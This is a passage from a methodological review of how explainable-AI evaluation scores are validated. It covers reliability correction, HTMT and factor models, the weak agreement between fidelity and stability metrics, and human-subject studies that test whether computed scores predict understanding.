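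If two scores correlate at 0.68 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.85, correcting for measurement error (disattenuation) gives a correlation of 0.68/√(0.80 × 0.85), or about 0.82.

The correction can be large. Rönkkö and Cho simulated surveys of 250 people in which two scales measured perfectly correlated constructs with three weak questions each. The raw scores correlated at only 0.41 on average, which would suggest that the scales measured quite different things. After correction, the average was about 1.03.

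The main weakness of this method is that it depends on accurate reliability estimates. If the reliabilities in the example above had been 0.70 and 0.65, the corrected correlation would have been 1.01, which is impossible for a true correlation. Researchers usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which uses the correlations between questions answered at one sitting. Alpha tends to be too low when some questions are better measures than others, which makes the corrected correlation too high. It also doesn't account for anything that affects all of a person's answers on the day, such as their mood. Rönkkö and Cho warn that such errors can push the corrected correlation either up or down.

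For computed scores, we can estimate reliability by repeating the calculation. The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues depends on randomly chosen sets of features, so new sets will give a slightly different score. Infidelity over all seven removals involves no random choice, so its reliability by this standard is 1 and the correction makes no adjustment for it.

But the score would change if we replaced the baseline of 0 with the mean of the training data. Whether that change is error depends on what the score is for. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of baseline is part of what we are measuring or only part of the procedure. If a team considers its baseline arbitrary, it should try several and treat the variation as noise, which lowers the reliability and raises the corrected correlation. It shouldn't do this if it chose the baseline for a reason, such as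 to compare a loan applicant with someone who was just approved.

### The Fornell–Larcker criterion and HTMT

Fornell and Larcker's test, from 1981, uses loadings. When each item belongs to one scale and all scores are standardised, an item's loading is its correlation with the construct. The average variance extracted (AVE) is the mean of the squared loadings:

AVE = (λ1² + λ2² + … + λk²) / k

Two scales pass the Fornell-Larcker test if each scale's average variance extracted (AVE) is greater than the squared correlation between the constructs, because a construct should share more variance with its own items than with another construct.

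Rönkkö and Cho give two examples that show what can go wrong:

| Loading of every item | AVE | Correlation between constructs | Squared correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.56 | Fail |
| 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 | Pass |

Only the more distinct pair fails, because the correlation between constructs is free of measurement error but the average variance extracted (AVE) isn't. Noisy items can therefore make two scales fail however different their constructs are. In simulated samples of 250 people with items of uneven quality, scales whose constructs correlated at 0.7 failed 91 per cent of the time. Published studies rarely report a failure. Rönkkö and Cho attribute this to many researchers mistakenly using the raw correlation between scale scores, which is lower than the correlation between constructs.

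The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, which Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt introduced in 2015, needs only the correlations between items:

HTMT = mean correlation between items of different scales / √(mean correlation within scale A × mean correlation within scale B)

Suppose items from different scales correlate at 0.60 on average, while items within the two scales correlate at 0.70 and 0.60. The HTMT is 0.60/√(0.70 × 0.60), or about 0.93. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher value, 0.99, between ratings of satisfaction with explanations and ratings of their understandability.

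Despite its name, the HTMT doesn't require several methods. Rönkkö and Cho prove that it is the old correction for unreliability in another form. We can check this with the same example by giving each scale three items. The scale scores then correlate at 0.783, and their reliabilities, by a version of alpha, are 0.875 and 0.818. Dividing 0.783 by √(0.875 × 0.818) gives 0.93 again.

The HTMT therefore has the same weaknesses, and it also assumes all items are equally good. When Rönkkö and Cho gave each scale one strong, one middling and one weak item, constructs that truly correlated at 0.90 had an average HTMT of 0.99. A researcher would probably conclude from this that two distinguishable constructs were the same.

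### Comparing factor models

Confirmatory factor analysis avoids that assumption by estimating a separate loading for each item. In its simplest form, the model for each item is:

item = loading × factor + error

A factor represents a construct statistically. To test whether perceived fidelity and self-rated understanding are distinct, a researcher fits one model with two correlated factors and another that fixes their correlation at 1 or merges them. The chi-square statistic measures how badly each model reproduces the observed relations between items. If fixing the correlation at 1 raises chi-square by more than 3.84, the difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the researcher concludes that the two factors are distinct.

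Merging factors was the most common technique in Rönkkö and Cho's review, used in 43 of the 73 relevant articles in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. It only tests whether the correlation between the factors is exactly 1. A significant result is much weaker evidence of distinctness than it sounds, because with enough participants even a correlation of 0.98 will differ significantly from 1, and few people would treat factors that closely correlated as separate qualities.

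The results also depend on assigning the items to the right factors. Agreement with "the explanation made it clear how the system decided" could reflect both perceived fidelity and understanding. If the model links this item only to understanding, the overlap inflates the estimated correlation between the factors. In the simulations, when a third of one scale's items also reflected the other construct and the model left this out, the average estimate of a true correlation of 0.70 was 0.82. With two thirds of the items, it was 0.89.

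Rönkkö and Cho recommend estimating the correlation from the two-factor model and looking at the upper limit of its 95 per cent confidence interval:

| Upper limit | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No problem |
| 0.8 to below 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to below 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

For a negative correlation, the procedure uses the absolute value of the lower limit. It puts the burden of proof on the claim that the measures are distinct. This seems right for explanations, since researchers often give separate names to qualities without testing whether their scores differ. However, a result of "no problem" means only that the procedure found no evidence of a problem.

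This burden is harder to meet in small studies. In the simulations, estimates of a true correlation of 0.70 had a standard deviation of about 0.11 with 50 people and 0.04 with 250. The upper limit of the interval would typically be roughly 0.92 in the smaller study and 0.78 in the larger one, so the same scales would be classified as having a moderate problem in the first and no problem in the second. A poor classification can therefore mean that the study was too small to tell, so it helps to report the whole interval.

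None of these methods work for comparing only three explainers, because three data points are too few for a factor model or a useful confidence interval. When a study has many explanations but each measure gives only one computed score per explanation, there are no separate items to analyse, but researchers can still correct the correlation between the measures using reliabilities from repeated runs.

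### Where 0.85 and 0.90 come from

Researchers often treat 0.85 or 0.90 as the highest acceptable correlation between supposedly distinct constructs. Rönkkö and Cho report that Henseler and colleagues took both numbers from earlier literature. In a later simulation, 0.85 gave the best balance between missed problems and false alarms, but Rönkkö and Cho show that such results depend largely on the simulation's design. They conclude that no simulation can find the ideal cut-off, and that researchers in a field have to agree on one.

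Their own classes summarise existing practice. Researchers generally accept two measures as distinct when they correlate below 0.8 and object when the correlation is above 0.9. In one study, researchers judged job satisfaction and organisational commitment insufficiently distinct because they correlated at 0.91, while researchers in another accepted the same two constructs at 0.78. Judgements vary between 0.8 and 0.9. One group accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.83, but another criticised grit as redundant with conscientiousness at 0.84.

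Nothing changes abruptly at either cut-off. Two constructs that correlate at 0.85 share 72 per cent of their variance, and at 0.90 they share 81 per cent. How much overlap we can tolerate depends on how we use the scores. Even with a correlation of 0.85, a bank that replaced fidelity tests with customers' ratings of clarity could miss clear explanations that give false reasons, which are the ones it most needs to catch.

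Even a perfectly measured correlation can't settle whether two measures capture different things. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, although one is biological and the other psychological, and they have different causes and consequences. A high correlation shows that two measures are hard to separate in a given set of data, which can happen for many reasons.

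They also describe two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one only below. Each shows zero when the temperature is out of its range. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45. Fidelity measures could behave similarly. The parameter randomisation check fails explainers whose explanations don't depend on the model and passes almost everything else, while infidelity can separate a good explanation from a slightly better one. Among reasonably good explainers, scores on the two measures could be nearly uncorrelated even if both tracked the same quality.

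### Is "explanation quality" a cause or a sum?

AVE, alpha, HTMT and the factor models above all assume that a scale is reflective, meaning that its items are effects of a single construct. Repeated readings of a person's height fit this model because the true height influences every reading. If the readings didn't correlate, that would suggest a faulty ruler.

Jacobs and Wallach's next example is socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, wealth, education and occupation. They note that there are arbitrarily many ways to do this. One is to treat status as made up of these parts. On that view, a pay rise improves someone's status, but status doesn't cause the pay rise. The result is a formative index:

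construct = weight 1 × part 1 + weight 2 × part 2 + …

The parts of a formative index need not correlate. If education and wealth were unrelated in some country, we would have more reason to measure both, because neither could stand in for the other.

A formative model suits overall explanation quality better. We call an explanation good partly because it is faithful, stable and comprehensible, and there is no general "goodness" that makes a faithful explanation easy to read. The constant explainer, for example, can be stable without being faithful. Low correlations between these qualities therefore wouldn't count against an index of overall quality, nor would a high alpha support it.

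The weights in a formative index are hard to choose. Suppose the constant explainer scores 0 for fidelity and 1 for both stability and comprehensibility, while a serious explainer scores 0.6 for all three. With equal weights, the constant explainer wins by 0.67 to 0.6. Someone who has to give an applicant the real reasons for a refusal would reject that ranking, and might require a minimum level of fidelity before considering anything else. We can't determine that minimum from correlations.

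Ratings may follow a different model from the qualities themselves. If people form a general impression of an explanation and answer every question from it, that impression causes all their ratings, and a one-factor model will fit them well. The good fit would be evidence about how people fill in questionnaires, but would not show that faithful explanations are comprehensible.

The same choice arises within a single quality. Answers to two questions about whether an explanation gives the system's real reasons should correlate, because both are meant to reflect perceived fidelity. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores need not correlate. In the earlier film review, the rationale "awful" scored perfectly on one and failed the other, and both results were informative.

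Applying a reflective statistic to such a pair can give misleading results. Suppose comprehensiveness and sufficiency correlate at only 0.05, two stability scores correlate at 0.70, and the average correlation between the fidelity scores and the stability scores is 0.20. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) is then 0.20/√(0.05 × 0.70), or about 1.07, which would normally suggest that fidelity and stability are the same thing. But the fidelity scores correlate only weakly with the stability scores, and the ratio is high because the two fidelity scores barely correlate with each other.

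## Do computed fidelity and stability scores move together?

Different fidelity scores often disagree with one another, so whether fidelity moves with stability depends partly on which score we choose. It also depends on the unit of analysis and on which explainers we compare.

### Agreement among fidelity scores

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked fidelity scores with methods that psychologists use to check tests. They trained one network to classify small photographs and explained its outputs for 10,000 images with four explainers, plus an edge detector that ignores the network. They scored fidelity in three ways:

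- Single-pixel correlation changes one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' attributions with the drops in the network's confidence. Higher is better.
- Most-relevant-first deletion removes up to 100 pixels in order of relevance and averages the drop in confidence. Higher is better.
- Least-relevant-first deletion does the same in the opposite order. Lower is better.

Tomsett and colleagues ranked the explainers separately for each image and measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. The highest alpha for any score was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The explainer with the best average score may therefore well not give the best explanation of the next image.

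They also correlated the scores with each other across images, separately for each explainer:

| Pair of scores | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel and most-relevant-first | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Single-pixel and least-relevant-first | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Most-relevant-first with two ways of replacing pixels | 0.57 | 0.77 |

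Low scores are good for least-relevant-first deletion. So unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the scores, which they don't mention doing, the 0.77 in the third row means that SHAP mostly did well by one test on the images where it did badly by the other. A likely reason is that the network's confidence in some images drops quickly whichever pixels we delete. The correlation would then reflect the network's predictions and have very little to do with the explanations.

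Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, made the comparison across explainers instead. They averaged each of 14 scores over 2,000 images, then compared how the scores ranked nine real explainers and three dummies: random noise, an edge detector and a fixed map highlighting the centre of the image. They did this for two networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and one network on the smaller images that Tomsett and colleagues used.

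No two of the six fidelity scores correlated significantly in all three settings. Two scores that correlate attributions with drops in confidence agreed fairly well on ImageNet (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.82 and 0.73), but not on the smaller images. The rankings also depended heavily on the colour used to replace deleted pixels. For some scores, the rankings under two colours correlated at less than 0.2. None of the six scores consistently ranked all three dummies at the bottom. Random error is unlikely to explain all of these results, because averaging over 2,000 images should remove most of it.

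The problem also occurs with tabular data. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three faithfulness scores on five tabular datasets. The researchers generated explanations by combining three explainers with four baselines, added random explanations, and ranked them all with each score. The rankings agreed little, whichever rank correlation they used.

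Barr and colleagues also tested the scores on explanations known to be correct. In logistic regression, a feature's contribution to the total, before the model converts that total to a probability, is its value times its coefficient. They shuffled a growing share of these explanations, so that more and more inputs had one that belonged to a different input. Only the ablation score got steadily worse, as it should. Ablation measures how fast the model's accuracy falls as features are disturbed in order of importance.

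The other two scores may have failed because they measure something other than agreement with the planted ranking. The bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of an explainer's results with the shape of the other explainers' results. If most of the explainers were bad, a bad one would probably score better than a good one. PGI adds noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the prediction changes. But a feature with a coefficient of 5 and a value of 0 contributes nothing to the output, while noise in that feature can change the output a lot. PGI can therefore score another ranking above the planted one even when it works as designed.

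### Consistent scores that still disagree

A score can rank explainers similarly across images and still disagree with other scores. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) joined four photographs, two of them from a target class, into a mosaic and checked whether the attributions fell on those two. Their scores include precision, the share of positive attribution that falls on the target class, and specificity, the share of attribution on the other photographs that is negative.

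On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, the alpha values for explainers that can produce negative attributions ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, clearly better than in the study by Tomsett and colleagues. Yet Fresz and colleagues report that the ranking of the explainers usually depended on which score was used. For instance, one explainer had high precision but a specificity close to 0, because it produced hardly any negative values. They judged the disagreement by eye and did not calculate a correlation between the scores, so we don't know how large the disagreement was. They also point out that an explainer could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph.

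Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, begin with a similar conflict, in which one fidelity score ranks the gradient method first of three explainers and another ranks it last. They argue that we can't check such scores directly, because we don't know the correct explanation of a neural network's output. Their framework, MetaQuantus, instead tests whether a score barely changes after a disturbance to the input or model that is too slight to change the prediction, and whether it changes clearly after a severe one.

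These requirements are sensible, but they test reliability rather than validity, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge. The model's confidence in its prediction would probably pass both tests, since it changes little under slight disturbances and a lot under severe ones. But it would be useless as a fidelity score, because it would be the same for every explanation of a given output.

These experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and mostly concern image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about newer models. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) still describes the field as lacking standard, reliable metrics. It also criticises M4, a benchmark for explainers, for testing faithfulness but not robustness (stability under changes of input). A benchmark that doesn't measure stability can't show whether fidelity and stability scores move together.

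### Comparing explainers on both qualities

On ImageNet, Stassin and colleagues found no significant correlation between any fidelity score and any stability score. They take this as consistent with the view that the two kinds of score measure different properties. But they had only 12 explainers and corrected for testing 91 pairs of scores, so a correlation would have had to reach roughly 0.7 to count as significant, and the study could easily have missed a weaker one.

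The dummies also affect the correlation. We can see how in the running example, 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), by adding a second dummy that draws each attribution at random between 0 and 2 every time it runs. Lower is better in both columns:

| Explainer | Infidelity over all seven removals | Lipschitz ratio when x3 moves to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.143 | 0.71 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 0.286 | 1.41 |
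| Constant | 0.571 | 0 |
| Random (typical scores) | 1.143 | 14 |

Across the original three explainers, infidelity and the Lipschitz ratio correlate at about −0.65, so better fidelity goes with worse stability. If we leave out the constant explainer, Shapley beats one-at-a-time removal on both measures. If we replace the constant explainer with the random one, which is also useless, the correlation rises above 0.99.

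Stassin and colleagues tested both kinds of dummy explainer, a fixed map and a random map, alongside real ones. As expected, the fixed map did best on the two sensitivity measures and the random map did badly. Their effects on the correlation could partly cancel out, so a result near zero could be due as much to the mix of dummies as to the real explainers.

Which explainers to compare depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator who wants to know whether a stability test would catch explainers that ignore the model has to include the constant explainer, which ignores the model and still passes. Someone choosing between SHAP and LIME should probably leave it out.

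The sign can also change with the unit of analysis. Suppose we look only at Shapley explanations and vary the input:

| Input | Infidelity over all seven removals | Lipschitz ratio when x3 moves to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.143 | 0.71 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 0.571 | 1.41 |
| (1, 3, 1) | 1.286 | 2.12 |

These scores have a correlation of 0.99. When x2 is larger, the product x2·x3 contributes more to the output and changes more when x3 changes, so both scores get worse. The same happens with one-at-a-time removal. Across explanations from either serious explainer, better fidelity goes with better stability, even though the correlation across the original three explainers is negative. A study that pooled explanations from several explainers would mix the positive correlation within each explainer with the negative correlation between explainers.

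### How smoothing can improve both

Smoothing averages the explanations for nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. This makes explanations more stable almost by definition, since the averages for two neighbouring inputs share most of their points. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing can also lower infidelity, though the reason for this is less obvious.

To see why, take the model f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(20x), with the angle in radians. The output rises with an average slope of 1, but with small ripples. The gradient is 3 at x = 0 and −1 at about x = 0.16, so it is a very unstable explanation. If we average it over several ripples, we get about 1 at both points. We can then compare what the two explanations imply when x falls from 0:

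| Fall in x | Actual fall in output | Implied by gradient | Implied by smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

For the large change, smoothing improves both fidelity and stability, because the ripples that make the gradient unstable also make it a poor guide to what happens further away. For the tiny change, smoothing still improves stability but makes fidelity worse, because it removes the ripples that matter at that scale.

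Yeh and colleagues prove a general result for each case. As changes to single features become vanishingly small, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the plain gradient, so smoothing does not reduce infidelity. For larger, varied changes, the best explanation is itself a weighted average of results from Integrated Gradients, a method that takes the mean gradient along a line between two inputs.

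Too much smoothing can also reduce fidelity. If a model's output rises until x = 10 and then falls at the same rate, averaging the slope over a wide region on both sides gives a value near 0, which is very stable but wrong almost everywhere. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want from explanations, cites evidence from Bansal and colleagues that averaging to reduce sensitivity can drastically reduce fidelity. It also cites the contrasting finding by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing guarantees an improvement under some assumptions. Both can be right, since the effect depends on how widely we average and on the size of the changes we use to test fidelity.

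This makes a single correlation a poor summary. If we smoothed an explainer by increasing amounts, its stability would keep improving, but its fidelity would improve at first and then get worse. The correlation across all the smoothing levels could be close to zero, even though the two are closely related at every stage.

### When language models explain their own answers

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) measured the fidelity and stability of explanations that language models write. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing. Three models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B) did this on ten datasets and scored how much each part of the records had contributed to their answers.

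To test stability, Teofili and colleagues prompted the models in three ways: with instructions alone, with a request to reason step by step, and with ten worked examples. They then compared the resulting feature rankings. Kendall's tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Each prompt asked for the answer as well as the explanation, so some of this instability may reflect real changes in the model's reasons.

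To test fidelity, they removed a growing share of the features the model had ranked highest and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. A smaller area is better, since accuracy should fall quickly when important features are removed. The models' own explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32. External explainers, which alter the records and observe how the model's answers change, scored below 0.1 but needed much more computation.

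Both failures are therefore common on average, but the study doesn't show whether they happen in the same cases. The fidelity score uses F1, which measures accuracy over a whole set of answers, so individual cases have a tau but no fidelity score to correlate it with.

The models also wrote counterfactual explanations. For each one, Teofili and colleagues tested whether the suggested change reversed the answer, and they measured how similar the suggestions were under different prompts. They report only averages, but the same data could be used to check, case by case, whether the suggestions that fail are also the ones that vary between prompts.

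The averages give mixed evidence on whether fidelity and stability move together. ChatGPT-5's feature scores were the most stable and the most faithful, which suggests that the two go together, but the comparison covers only three models. Claude's feature scores changed considerably from prompt to prompt while their average fidelity changed little, so different rankings can evidently be about equally faithful. Only two of 12 comparisons between prompts for Claude, which covered both feature scores and counterfactuals, were statistically significant.

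The outside explainers were also faithful but inconsistent in another way. Teofili and colleagues compared explanations that scored whole fields, such as a product's title, with ones that scored single words. For CERTA, one of the most faithful explainers in the study, the field rankings from the two types of explanation had an average tau of only 0.15 when it explained ChatGPT-5.

Without worked examples, Claude's explanations had much better fidelity scores when its answer was right, by about 0.47. Teofili and colleagues suggest that harder cases may produce both wrong answers and less coherent explanations. Such cases might well make explanations unstable too, which would give fidelity and stability scores a common cause. But if F1 compares answers with the correct labels, as the paper's description suggests, a good explanation of a wrong answer could get a bad fidelity score. Removing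 the features that caused the mistake can correct it, which raises accuracy and increases the area.

### Can fidelity differ from stability if it doesn't agree with itself?

A weak correlation between a fidelity score and a stability score is little evidence that they measure different things unless different fidelity scores correlate more strongly with each other than with stability. In the running example they don't. Across the original three explainers, infidelity over single removals has a correlation of 0.65 with infidelity over all seven, but exactly −1 with the Lipschitz ratio, which measures stability.

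Switching between the two versions also changes which of the two serious explainers scores as more faithful, but Shapley is the more stable one under both versions. One researcher could therefore report that fidelity and stability go together, and another that they conflict, without either making a mistake.

Three explainers are too few to establish anything about real ones, and the larger studies can't easily show whether fidelity and stability are separate qualities either. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations as low as 0.00 between two scores that are both meant to measure fidelity. A correlation of 0.1 between one of those scores and a stability score would therefore be weak evidence that fidelity and stability are separate, because the same reasoning would imply that the two fidelity scores measure separate qualities too.

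Stability scores agree with each other somewhat better than fidelity scores do. In the study by Stassin and colleagues, maximum and average sensitivity ranked the explainers almost identically, with a tau between 0.88 and 1, which is unsurprising because both summarize the same changes. But the Lipschitz measure ranked the edge detector among the best explainers, while the sensitivity measures ranked it poorly.

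If both scores are reliable, a researcher can still show, for example, that infidelity over single removals differs from maximum sensitivity across a stated set of explainers. That finding wouldn't automatically apply to a study that measured fidelity by deleting the most relevant pixels first.

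## Do computed scores predict what people understand?

Two experiments from 2021 compared computed scores with people's performance, and both found that the scores predicted it poorly. They provide only limited evidence about fidelity scores, because one experiment didn't measure fidelity and the other compared only six explainers.

### Judging whether a classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to decide whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some people also saw a heatmap from one of two explainers. Grad-CAM uses gradients in the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions, and Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier as confident as possible. Others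 saw a heatmap from software that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier, and another group saw three similar training images with the predicted label.

One set of pictures covered everyday categories from ImageNet and the other covered breeds of dog. The researchers had altered a third of the pictures to fool the classifier. The average accuracy of each group was:

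| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so people gained nothing measurable from a heatmap that depended on the classifier. On dog images, people shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people shown heatmaps that ignored the classifier. This is probably because people can judge a label by looking at the picture, without needing to know how the classifier reached it.

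Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three automatic scores predicted people's accuracy. All three scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box a person drew around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations across pictures were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

We can learn little about fidelity from these results, because overlap with a box is closer to a measure of plausibility. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a heatmap that highlights the right object can still misrepresent how the network works.

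The correlations are also limited to pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, because the boxes mark the true object. The right answer was therefore always "yes". If a neat heatmap made people more inclined to agree with the classifier, it would raise their accuracy on these pictures and produce a positive correlation, even if they had learned nothing from it. The same heatmap would lower their accuracy on pictures that the classifier got wrong.

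The human scores were noisy too. Each group had about 30 people, and each person judged 30 of the 450 pictures, so a typical picture's accuracy came from about two answers. If people's true accuracy averages 80 per cent and varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, then with two answers per picture the observed accuracy has a reliability of only 0.4. Correcting for this would raise the highest correlation from 0.22 to 0.35, which is still modest, and would barely change the correlations near zero.

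### Learning to predict a model

The second experiment is more informative, because it tested understanding of the model and used real fidelity scores. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. Three times, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. This prevents people from scoring well just because a heatmap reveals the prediction, which can happen in other forward-simulation studies.

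The tasks involved three models:

- One told huskies from wolves, mostly by looking at the background. The explanations were supposed to reveal this bias.
- One told apart two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to distinguish.
- One confused two species of fox. Half of the pictures were ones it had got wrong.

Colin and colleagues define an explainer's usefulness as the accuracy of people who studied with its heatmaps, divided by the accuracy of people who studied without any. A value of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. They compared six explainers:

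| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for huskies and wolves, as were Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for leaves. No explainer helped with the foxes.

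Colin and colleagues then plotted usefulness against three fidelity scores. Two track the model's output as the most important pixels are removed or added, and the third is the faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues. None predicted usefulness. Some of the least useful explainers had some of the best fidelity scores, and Colin and colleagues suggest that too much focus on fidelity may even make explanations less useful.

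The data are too limited to support that suggestion. With six explainers, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant, so a strong positive or negative relationship could easily go undetected. Pooling the tasks gives more data points, but they come from the same six explainers and from models that differ in many other ways.

No single ranking of the explainers could have predicted their usefulness on every task. Across the six explainers, usefulness for huskies and wolves correlates at only about 0.18 with usefulness for leaves. Colin and colleagues think this is because the husky and wolf model relied on a large area of background, which a coarse heatmap shows well, while the leaf model relied on fine details such as veins. If so, an explainer's usefulness depends partly on the model it explains, and a fidelity score could predict usefulness only if it changed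 with the model in the same way.

### Noise and restricted range

The three tasks also differ in how much of the variation in usefulness a score could predict. Each group gave about 630 test answers, so some of the differences between explainers must come from chance. From the published accuracies, we estimate that chance accounts for roughly 7 per cent of the variance in usefulness for huskies and wolves, 46 per cent for leaves and 76 per cent for foxes. These estimates are probably too low, because they ignore differences in ability between participants. On the fox task, a score could have correlated strongly with usefulness only by luck.

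A restricted range of explainers lowers correlations as well. All six explainers are serious methods, and researchers tend to drop a method if its fidelity is obviously bad. If r is the correlation across a wide range of explainers, and u is the standard deviation of fidelity in the narrower group divided by that in the wider one, then under the usual assumptions:

correlation in the narrower group = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

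Suppose the correlation between fidelity and usefulness is 0.7 across all explainers, but the six in a study vary only 40 per cent as much in fidelity as the full set. The expected correlation falls to 0.37. If noise makes up 46 per cent of the variance in usefulness, as it may for the leaves, the expected correlation falls further, to 0.27. A study of six explainers would very probably report no relationship.

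The experiment's control group studied with heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the model. The usefulness scores for these heatmaps were 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so they gave little or no help. For huskies and wolves, all six actual explainers did better. This hints that fidelity may matter a great deal when the alternative is a heatmap unrelated to the model, but much less when choosing between SmoothGrad and Occlusion. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where people judged the label instead of predicting the model, using heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier did no measurable harm.

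### A score that did predict performance

Noise and the small number of explainers can't be the whole explanation, because another computed score did much better on the same data. Colin and colleagues suspected that a heatmap fails when people can't tell which feature to look for in the highlighted area. Knowing that a model relied on a fox's ears doesn't help if the ears of both species look the same. For each explainer, they calculated the visual similarity between the patches it highlighted in the two classes, using a measure that approximates human judgements.

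From their published figures, we calculate a correlation between this similarity and usefulness of about −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. The heatmaps helped less when the highlighted patches looked more alike. The correlation weakens as the share of variance due to chance grows, as we would expect if the underlying relationship were similar in all three tasks but increasingly obscured by noise.

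This suggests that a score can predict understanding better if it takes account of what people can see in an explanation. Fidelity scores don't, because they don't depend on the reader. But Colin and colleagues proposed the similarity score to explain a failure they had already observed, and they tested it on the same three tasks. That is an easy test, so the score needs to predict the results of a new experiment before anyone uses it in place of one. It also can't replace fidelity, because an explainer could score well by highlighting patches that look very different but that the model never uses.

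### Validation against people without any participants

More recent work has tried to link computed scores to human judgement without running an experiment. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, propose a score that rewards an explainer for identifying a small set of features that the model needs. At each level k, it removes the k per cent of features that the explainer ranks lowest, and separately removes all the others. It then computes:

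EPC(k) = (k/100) × (accuracy without the lowest-ranked features − accuracy without the highest-ranked features) / original accuracy

The final score measures how close this curve comes to the ideal line, k/100. A score of 1 means the curve matches the line, but the score can exceed 1 if removing unhelpful features makes the model more accurate.

To check the score against human judgement, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They recorded which words each explainer most often ranked as the strongest evidence for or against, and compared the results with AFINN, a list of English words that people have rated from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive):

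| Explainer | EPC score | Correlation with AFINN |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Linear Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The two columns give the same order of explainers, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández present this as evidence that their score captures a kind of fidelity that agrees with human judgement. However, two of the four explainers are mathematically equivalent in this setting, which leaves only three to rank, and two unrelated scores would rank three explainers in the same order one time in six.

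The comparison also concerns plausibility instead of comprehension, because nobody read the explanations. Scoring against the word list can even penalise a faithful explanation. The word that Integrated Gradients ranked most consistently as positive was "7", probably because reviewers often give a film 7 out of 10. If the network used these ratings as a shortcut, an explanation should highlight "7", and a reader would learn something useful from it. But "7" has no emotional meaning in AFINN, so highlighting it lowers the explainer's agreement with the list.

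### Do people notice fidelity or stability?

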